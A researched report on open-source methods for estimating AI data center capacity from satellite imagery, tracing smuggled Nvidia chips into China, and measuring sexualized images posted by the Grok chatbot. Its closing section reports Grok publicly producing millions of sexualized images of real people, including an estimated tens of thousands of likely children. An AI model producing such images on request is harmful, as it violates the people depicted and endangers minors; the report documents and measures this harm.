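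To tell a data center from a warehouse or a factory, the researchers look for three kinds of equipment together:

- cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, standing around the building or on its roof
- backup generators, which are plain rectangular units in a row along the building
- a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China often sits inside a building of its own

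FAS adds that a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. A substation next door may serve a different facility.

Investigators can also estimate a data center's power from its air permit. Companies often install enough backup generators to run the whole site at peak demand, so the total capacity of the generators listed in the permit gives a rough figure. But some sites have much less backup, and Epoch AI finds this is increasingly common among the largest.

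Permits are also among the best sources on future plans, but those plans can be delayed. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to pass 1,000 MW of total power, including cooling, in May 2026. A year after making that forecast, Epoch AI listed the site's IT power as 676 MW, which would put total power below 950 MW even with a generous allowance for overheads.

### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove it. The amount of cooling outside is therefore a clue to the amount of power inside. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

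IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. The researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless they have better evidence.

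Two more formulas lead from IT power to computing capacity:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = (number of chips × operations per second per chip) ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Their product is 1.74 for one recent Nvidia design. An H100 can perform 1.979 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second.

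A hypothetical building has 100 MW of IT power and is filled with chips that each draw 1,200 watts and perform like 2.5 H100s. Including overheads, each chip accounts for about 2,090 watts, so the building would hold about 48,000 chips, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s.

The researchers usually do not know which chips a building contains, so they infer the type from the owner, the opening date and the chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the opening. Occasionally a company discloses its chips, and the researchers can then calculate IT power from the chips instead of the other way around. Epoch AI trusts that result more than an estimate based on counting fans.

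### Seven towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave the capacity differently, as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

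144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, so the fans gave a very accurate estimate of cooling capacity, but this does not confirm the building's IT power. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of at most 1.2 would give at least 175 MW, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at 79 MW. Google may have installed spare cooling, or Epoch AI may have had other evidence for the lower figure. Applying the general formula to the seven towers would have given more than twice the IT power in the database.

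The computing capacity is even less certain. The database lists 79 MW for each of five buildings at Omaha, of which three are probably running and two are planned. Its estimate is 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first building, which opened in April 2024, and about 400,000 for the fifth, due in mid-2028. Since the power is the same, the tenfold difference comes entirely from assumptions about which Google chips each building will hold.

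### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch AI has seen smaller errors. When it could compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so it may be less accurate on new cases.

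Their further analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Combining sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports and some from the models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

Larger errors arise when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and their model estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts. They recognized that this was unrealistic for a building of its size, and later learned what the units were. They might not have noticed a mistake that inflated the estimate by only 50%.

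Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium AI chips. The cooling model does not cover these buildings, so the researchers need other evidence, such as permits. They expect this building design to become less workable as chips pack more power into the same space.

Cooling designs also vary between countries. In September 2026, staff of the research company SemiAnalysis visited Galaxy, a campus in Inner Mongolia planned for up to 800 MW. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Galaxy's cooling system has no central chillers. An analyst who relied on counting chillers could badly underestimate such a site's computing power.

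### A legal cap of 100 megawatts

Suppose a law or treaty capped a data center's IT power at 100 MW, and an outside investigator estimated a site's at 120 MW. With an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 either way, there is a four-in-five chance that the true figure is between about 86 and 168 MW, so the site may well be legal.

Investigators can estimate roughly how likely a breach is. The table assumes that they know nothing about the site beyond the estimate of its computing power, and that errors are lognormal, so an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it.

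| Estimated IT power | Range within a factor of 1.4 | Chance that the true figure is above 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 71–140 MW | 50% |
| 120 MW | 86–168 MW | About 76% |
| 140 MW | 100–196 MW | 90% |
| 185 MW | 132–259 MW | About 99% |

A 76% chance justifies asking questions, but not declaring that a company broke the law. The real chance could be lower, because many companies would presumably build just below the cap. A legal 95 MW site would produce an estimate of 120 MW or more nearly one time in five, so if there were many such sites and few illegal ones, most of the alarms at 120 MW could be false.

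Whether a site breaches a power cap also depends on whether the cap applies to IT power, total power, or average consumption. A site with 90 MW of IT power could use 108 to 126 MW in total, including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI reports that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so a site with a capacity of 120 MW might draw only 72 to 96 MW on average. If the law limited average consumption, even a perfect estimate of IT power would not show a breach.

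### How much the database misses

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It based this estimate on a comparison between the capacity of the sites in the database and its estimate of all the AI chips sold. The interval is wide because both quantities are uncertain. The share was about 15% when the database launched 13 months earlier, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September 2026, when the database had 86 sites.

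Some of the other 54% is at sites the researchers never tried to assess, so that figure is not the share the method fails to detect. They concentrate on the largest sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. The rest of the missing capacity may include sites so obscure that no news story or database mentions them. Data centers below 100 MW could also add up to a lot of capacity.

China is the most obvious gap. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. According to a local report cited by Tan and colleagues, 22 data center projects were under construction in one high-tech zone of Inner Mongolia. Not all of these will house AI chips, but the number suggests that the database could be missing many sites in China.

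### A construction claim in Ajman

Checking whether a building exists yet is much easier than estimating what it will contain. In October 2024 Khazna, a large data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW AI data center in the emirate of Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. FAS compared the company's announcements with satellite images taken over the following year.

The first claim held up. On October 15, 2024, Khazna said it had broken ground, and a free, low-resolution image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter.

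In a press release on April 21, 2025, the company said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier, on April 3, showed unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end. The gap leaves some room for doubt, but later images are hard to reconcile with the claim. They showed what looked like concrete slabs being laid over the foundation layer in late May and June, and a metal framework that was only nearing completion in August.

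FAS concludes that the press release was optimistic or timed to make the project look ahead of schedule, but acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The images are good evidence of how far the work had progressed, but they cannot show whether anyone meant to mislead.

Khazna also pushed back its schedule. In 2024 it promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026. FAS considers the later date much more realistic because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Although these changes broke no permit or law, they give investors and governments a reason to check construction milestones before relying on them, and low-resolution images may be enough for that.

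### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, China, is a harder test because fewer public documents were available. US export controls also make the number of chips there politically interesting. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used high-resolution satellite images to estimate the campus's capacity.

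The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, the roofs had few or no cooling units, so Cottier and Bye concluded that those buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling, and the model's estimate of their combined IT power was 286 MW.

They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. This evidence indicated that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026.

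Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Estimates can also rely on sources other than images and sales. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the four buildings' capacity of 286 MW by a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the Horinger area, so it lists 216 MW for when all four are running. Satellite images can't verify the occupancy figure. The fourth building's expected opening in December is based partly on a local government announcement about a completion filing.

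There is no inspection or admission to compare with the result. Cottier and Bye checked its plausibility and found that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March. This shows that the result is not absurd, but it is not independent confirmation because their estimate of the chips relied on the same sales data.

Their main conclusion would hold even if their estimate were far off. They estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis and the largest in the world. Even at the top of the interval, it would have only about an eighth. The same uncertainty would make a finding about a 100 MW cap worthless, but it matters little when the gap is fourteenfold.

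The claim that Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centers in China is less certain, because Cottier and Bye may have missed other large ones. They searched the country's main hubs broadly and found two campuses likely to match or slightly exceed it.

H100-equivalents may also overstate how useful Chinese chips are, because the unit is based on operations per second, not on how easy the chips are to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

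### Whose chips, and what they are doing

An image of a data center rarely shows who is using it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from Oracle, Amazon and others, often under secret arrangements, and several customers may share a building. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha data center but marks this "speculative". Its estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use draw on the developers' own disclosures of power capacity, financial filings and analysts' estimates as well as its work on data centers, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

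Thermal images can help show that a site is running, but not that it is running AI. In January 2026, the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, showing heat from the cooling systems and transformers. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the site was a bitcoin mine.

Determining what an AI data center is being used for is even harder. The same chips can train a new model one week and answer users' questions the next, without any outside change that a satellite would detect. Baker and colleagues think that measurements of power use might distinguish training from deployment, but too coarsely to verify compliance with most rules about either. Overhead images could not show which model a company was training or whether it had done the safety tests it promised.

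### Looking for undeclared data centers

Some proposals for international AI agreements would use satellites to find data centers that a government had not declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests looking for specialized cooling units, and considers infrared images particularly promising because so much heat is difficult to mask. It also suggests monitoring electricity use, though a government might have to spy to get another country's grid data. The paper acknowledges that a state could try to hide a data center by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant.

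FAS doubts that analysts can identify even very large data centers without already knowing roughly where they are, since the buildings may look too generic. Software that searches for them automatically is still mostly an idea. Epoch AI's experience is consistent with this, since its researchers found the Mississippi buildings after a newspaper had named the county, and they searched for Chinese sites in known hubs. The analysts who found China's missile silos also started without an address, but they were looking for an unusual kind of dome in an empty desert.

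In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study AI computing power, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking its spread. According to FAS, their reasons were that the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from images. FAS agrees that satellite images cannot show chips, but says they can still provide an independent check on construction and a broad estimate of capacity.

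Later evidence supports FAS on capacity, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about chips. The chip counts for Horinger came from sales estimates, and at Omaha the assumed type of chip changes the estimate by a factor of ten. They also have a point about consumption, because fans indicate only how much power a site could use.

Small sites are a more serious obstacle for an agreement. The methods that FAS describes are meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100s, and developers are getting better at training a single model across distant data centers. Hiding has become easier since that 2024 calculation, because 6 MW would support about 7,000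 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's current ratio of computing capacity to power.

The paper therefore recommends concentrating on the chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories, while also monitoring data centers. This approach is less reliable because smugglers have already moved some chips out of sight.

Satellites would be more useful for enforcing a rule about very large sites. Among the data centers Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1,000 MW of total power ranged from one year to 3.6 years. At Horinger, builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Other governments would have had well over a year before then to ask what the site was for.

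Inspectors could also use rough estimates to decide which sites to visit, the role Baker and colleagues suggest for satellite images and open sources. Under a 100 MW cap, they could visit every known site with an estimate above 71 MW. By the assumptions in the table, they would miss about one in ten sites right at the limit and a smaller share of larger ones. They would also visit many lawful sites, and some governments would object. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some data centers run classified government networks, and that more than 80% of the power data centers used in 2024 went to purposes other than AI.

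## Smuggled AI chips

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China. In October 2023 the department extended the rules to more chips, and in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. It lifted the H20 restriction that July. Since January 2026 it has been able to license chips no more powerful than Nvidia's H200 case by case, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

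A restricted chip in China is therefore not always evidence of a breach. Fortune (2025) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek says it acquired its A100 and H800 chips before the controls covered them. In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organizations had obtained restricted chips inside servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro. But it could not determine whether the resellers had bought the servers before the rules tightened, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

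Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. US rules generally allowed them to rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2026 researchers reported traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). But a model trained on chips rented abroad would presumably have the same traces.

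### Shell companies and open advertisements

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes two main smuggling routes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on, sometimes labeled as tea or toys. In the other, a real cloud company outside China buys large numbers directly from Nvidia or a server maker and passes some of them on. Brokers then sell the chips inside China.

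Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of export-restricted AI chips, so traders advertise them and reporters can call the sellers. In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25. The next month, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One vendor described an order of 2,000 chips.

A year later, the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* estimated that sales of smuggled chips exceeded $1 billion in the three months after the H20 ban. One reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of this. The reporters drew on sales contracts, interviews with distributors, and photos and videos of servers. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market with no shortage. The packaging carried the logos of Supermicro, Dell and Asus,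 though the newspaper did not suggest that these companies knew about the sales.

Contracts are better evidence than advertisements, because a trader may advertise chips he does not have. In August 2025 the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus released a film, *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*, in which its host meets people who trade, repair and use restricted chips in China. Such footage is hard to dismiss as boasting, but interviews with a few willing people cannot show how large the market is.

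### What customs records miss

Customs records can reveal individual shipments. The open-source research group AEOW/INPACT (2025) searched trade data and found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

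C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. Universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts.

These sums are much smaller than the Financial Times' $1 billion, mainly because the method finds a chip only if a document names it. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). AP's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, falsely declared as electric components. A search of trade data for "H100" would probably have missed both.

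Investigators can partly get around false labels by comparing two countries' trade totals, because smugglers have less reason to lie to Chinese customs than to Malaysian customs. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

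Part of the $3.2 billion gap may reflect differences in how countries record trade rather than smuggling. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going, so a Malaysian-made server sold through Hong Kong can appear in China's figure for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figure for exports to China. The totals also don't show which servers contained restricted chips.

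### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and soon became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. The article based this on anonymous interviews with more than half a dozen current and former officials and other people familiar with the companies. The reporters also found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office, which looks odd for such a large buyer, although a cloud company keeps its servers elsewhere.

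Bloomberg then found a more specific discrepancy. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's data centers. Some of the other 50,000 could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia had not checked, so they were not necessarily in China. Customs data alone could not have revealed the gap, because the lower count came from Nvidia's inspections.

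The clearest evidence appeared a year later, in loan records. Chinese companies often borrow against their computers, and a central-bank registry lists the collateral. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports on dozens of filings by companies linked to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed. The filings list up to 764 servers and computing modules, many of them at one Shanghai data center. Reuters cautions that the filings do not establish whether the servers contained banned chips, or how and when they entered China.

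One entry described 1,024 chips with a combined "989 PFLOPs" of computing power. That is about 0.97 quadrillion operations per second per chip, close to the 0.99 quadrillion an H100 can perform at 16-bit precision and several times what an H20 can do. But the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023, has the same rating as the H100, so the figure helps narrow down the type of chip but doesn't prove a breach of export controls.

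Two days after the Reuters story, Bloomberg reported that Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active at the same data center, had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. The filing included a serial number. According to *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026), Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. On 30 November, Gigabyte matched the number to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, and said it did not know how the server had reached China.

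The records are strong evidence of diversion because the borrower and the manufacturer kept them for different purposes, and the rack was too new to have entered China before the controls. It is still unclear who moved the rack. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), Gigabyte did not name the customer, and Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

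The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November. The company denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

### From 10,000 chips to 1.6 million

To estimate how many chips smugglers moved to China in 2024, CNAS simulated the two routes many times, varying inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The median was about 140,000 chips, and the estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

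CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave stock figures averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied around 100,000 H100s in total, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have been offering the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China across 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power and eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus.

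Half of the method starts from a list of alleged diversions, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody detected. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = (alleged chips × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

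| Share of alleged chips that reached China | 80% of smuggling detected | 25% detected | 10% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 176,000 | 564,000 | 1.4 million |
| 80% | 282,000 | 902,000 | 2.3 million |

Epoch AI's full model varies the inputs case by case, and its estimate from diversion alone is about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. That is close to the first row of the table. The detection rate affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

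The other half of the method starts from the market inside China, multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year and adding an allowance for chips that bypass vendors. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors and annual sales of 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor, a nearly sixtyfold range. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

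The two halves roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they draw on some of the same press reports. Different groups' estimates are not independent either. Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from CNAS, and the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years also starts from the CNAS figure for 2024.

### What prosecutors found that reporters had not

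Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions also makes it possible to compare what outsiders and governments found.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees, US indictment | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 39% |
| Smaller prosecutions in the US and Singapore | 19,000 | 7% |
| Traders described by reporters | 9,000 | 3% |

Two cases make up almost 90% of the total. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips turned up in a Malaysian warehouse, the total would fall to about 171,000.

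In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. They say $510 million of these reached China in April and May 2025, and suggest that most of the rest did too. The Financial Times found Supermicro servers on the Chinese black market during the same months, but it did not identify the alleged scheme, and nobody has shown that the servers it found were among those allegedly diverted. The Commerce Department had blocked shipments to the front company long before the charges became public.

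*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) shows that prosecutors had evidence reporters could hardly have obtained. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025. Reporters had correctly described that pattern in 2024, before any of these cases. But Epoch AI lists the traders whom reporters interviewed separately from the people later charged.

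Few of the allegations have gone through the courts. The best confirmation comes from the case of Hao Global, a US company, where a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

An anonymous tip led Singapore to charge three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million. The servers had gone to Malaysia. Even with police powers, Singapore's authorities did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed there, the law minister said, according to Fortune (2025).

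It is hard to say whether journalists or the government identified Megaspeed first. The Commerce Department was already investigating when The New York Times published its story, and officials were among the newspaper's sources. But the story made the case public, and within days Senator Cotton's office sent the Commerce Secretary a letter about it. The blacklisting came more than a year later.

CNAS suggests that governments are slow partly because their enforcement budgets are small compared with smugglers' profits. It calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while the responsible US agency had $55 million for a year of export enforcement.

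### Nvidia's changing answer

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He said a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would carry one off in a backpack. The rack in the Shanghai loan filing is this kind of system. Tom's Hardware contrasted Nvidia's denial with the healthy black market in China.

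Huang had changed his position by the time he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

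Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, at least as far as Nvidia is concerned, but it does little to confirm the estimates of volume. He may have been relying partly on the same press reports as everyone else.

Jensen Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted its technology. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that it was still investigating and Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. He also denied sharing sensitive company information with Alice Huang, with whom he had had a relationship.

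AP reports that the Justice Department is also investigating, and Mollman and Feldman report that lawmakers signaled their own investigation was far from over. So far none of the outside investigations has shown that Nvidia knowingly sold to smugglers. Investigators who trace a rack to Shanghai can't tell from that alone what its supplier knew when it sold the chips.

Letters from the Commerce Department might show what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed. One Republican senator has demanded any such letters, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

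## Counting sexualized images made by Grok

X users can get a public reply from Grok by mentioning its account in a post. During December 2025, more and more users asked it to undress people in photographs. On 29 December X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent, and two days later Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

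People usually misuse chatbots in private conversations, but Grok posted these images as public replies, so outsiders could collect them in bulk. Sexualized images clearly existed, but it was harder to determine how many there were and how many showed children.

### Three samples

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published the first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted from 25 December to 1 January, without filtering for content. A Google AI model classified 53% of them as showing someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. Bouchaud did not claim that the collection represented everything Grok had posted, and gave no total.

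The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research, estimated the total from a random sample of 20,000 out of about 4.6 million images. It found that 65% of the sample was sexualized, which implies about 3.0 million sexualized images overall. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids.

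The New York Times published its own estimate the same day, 22 January. Its reporters ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find images of women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

| | AI Forensics | CCDH | New York Times |
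|---|---|---|---|
| Period sampled | 25 December–1 January | 29 December–8 January | 1–7 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Photorealistic sexualized images of anyone | Sexualized images of women |
| Classifier | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini | Two AI models |
| Share of images | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
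| Estimated total | None | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |

The overall totals of 4.4 and 4.6 million images are compatible, because CCDH started counting two days earlier. The estimates of the sexualized share differ much more. In early January another researcher, Genevieve Oh, put it higher still, at 85%, according to TechSpot.

### Sampling error and classifier error

CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, according to the results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

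margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share found and *n* is the number of images examined. For a share of 65% in a sample of 20,000 images, the margin is 0.66 percentage points. Scaled up to 4.6 million images, that gives an estimate of 3.0 million, plus or minus about 30,000. The Times examined 26 times as many images, which would shrink the margin to about 0.13 points if it chose them at random, but the sampling error was already too small to matter.

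Mistakes by the classifier matter more. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH's model had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualized, with recall, the share of sexualized images that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the model's precision and recall are both 95%, its false alarms and misses cancel out, and the estimate remains 3.0 million. But a model that caught every sexualized image and was right about only 90.5% of the images it flagged would also score 95%, and the true total would then be about 2.7 million. If the model instead made no false alarms but caught only 90.5% of sexualized images, the true total would be about 3.3 million. This range is roughly ten times as wide as the one from sampling error, and it assumes that the model was as accurate on the sample as in CCDH's tests.

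Bouchaud checked the Google model's results against a manual examination of 100 images, which confirmed the proportions. This check would have exposed a badly broken classifier, but a sample of 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it could not distinguish a true share of 55% from one of 50% or 60%.

The largest differences come from what each group counted. The gap between CCDH's 65% and the Times' 41% is about 1.1 million images. The Times counted only images of women, who made up 81% of the images of people in minimal attire in AI Forensics' sample. If the same was true of CCDH's sample, its figure for women alone would be about 53%, which would close half the gap. The rest probably reflects the Times' more cautious approach and CCDH's inclusion of all swimwear, which means that a realistic picture of Musk in a bikini would count as sexualized.

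Applying the 81% to AI Forensics' figure gives 43% for women, almost the same as the Times' result. This is weaker confirmation than it looks because six of the eight days AI Forensics covered came before the surge, and an image of a woman in a bikini does not necessarily count as sexual under the Times' method.

All three groups nevertheless found that a large share of what Grok was posting showed people in sexualized or very revealing images. Correcting for classifier errors could not plausibly lower the count from millions of images to a few thousand.

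### The estimate of 23,000 images of children

CCDH found 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample, about 0.5%, and estimated a total of 23,338 on X by extrapolation. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for the total.

False positives could have distorted this number far more than the overall total. If the model wrongly flagged just one in 400 of the other images in the sample, about 50 of the 101 cases would be false. The hypothetical search for undeclared data centers had the same problem.

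So it matters a great deal that people reviewed these images. According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH checked all the images of children by hand to confirm that the subjects were clearly minors. A CCDH spokesperson described the whole sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. It is less clear that people looked at all 20,000 images, because CCDH describes the analysis as "AI-assisted" in its results table.

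Manually checking flagged images removes false positives, but it does not find children the model classified as adults. Reviewers who accept only clear cases will also leave out many older teenagers, whose age is hard to judge from a picture. The estimate could therefore be too low. It also excludes about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which CCDH estimated separately.

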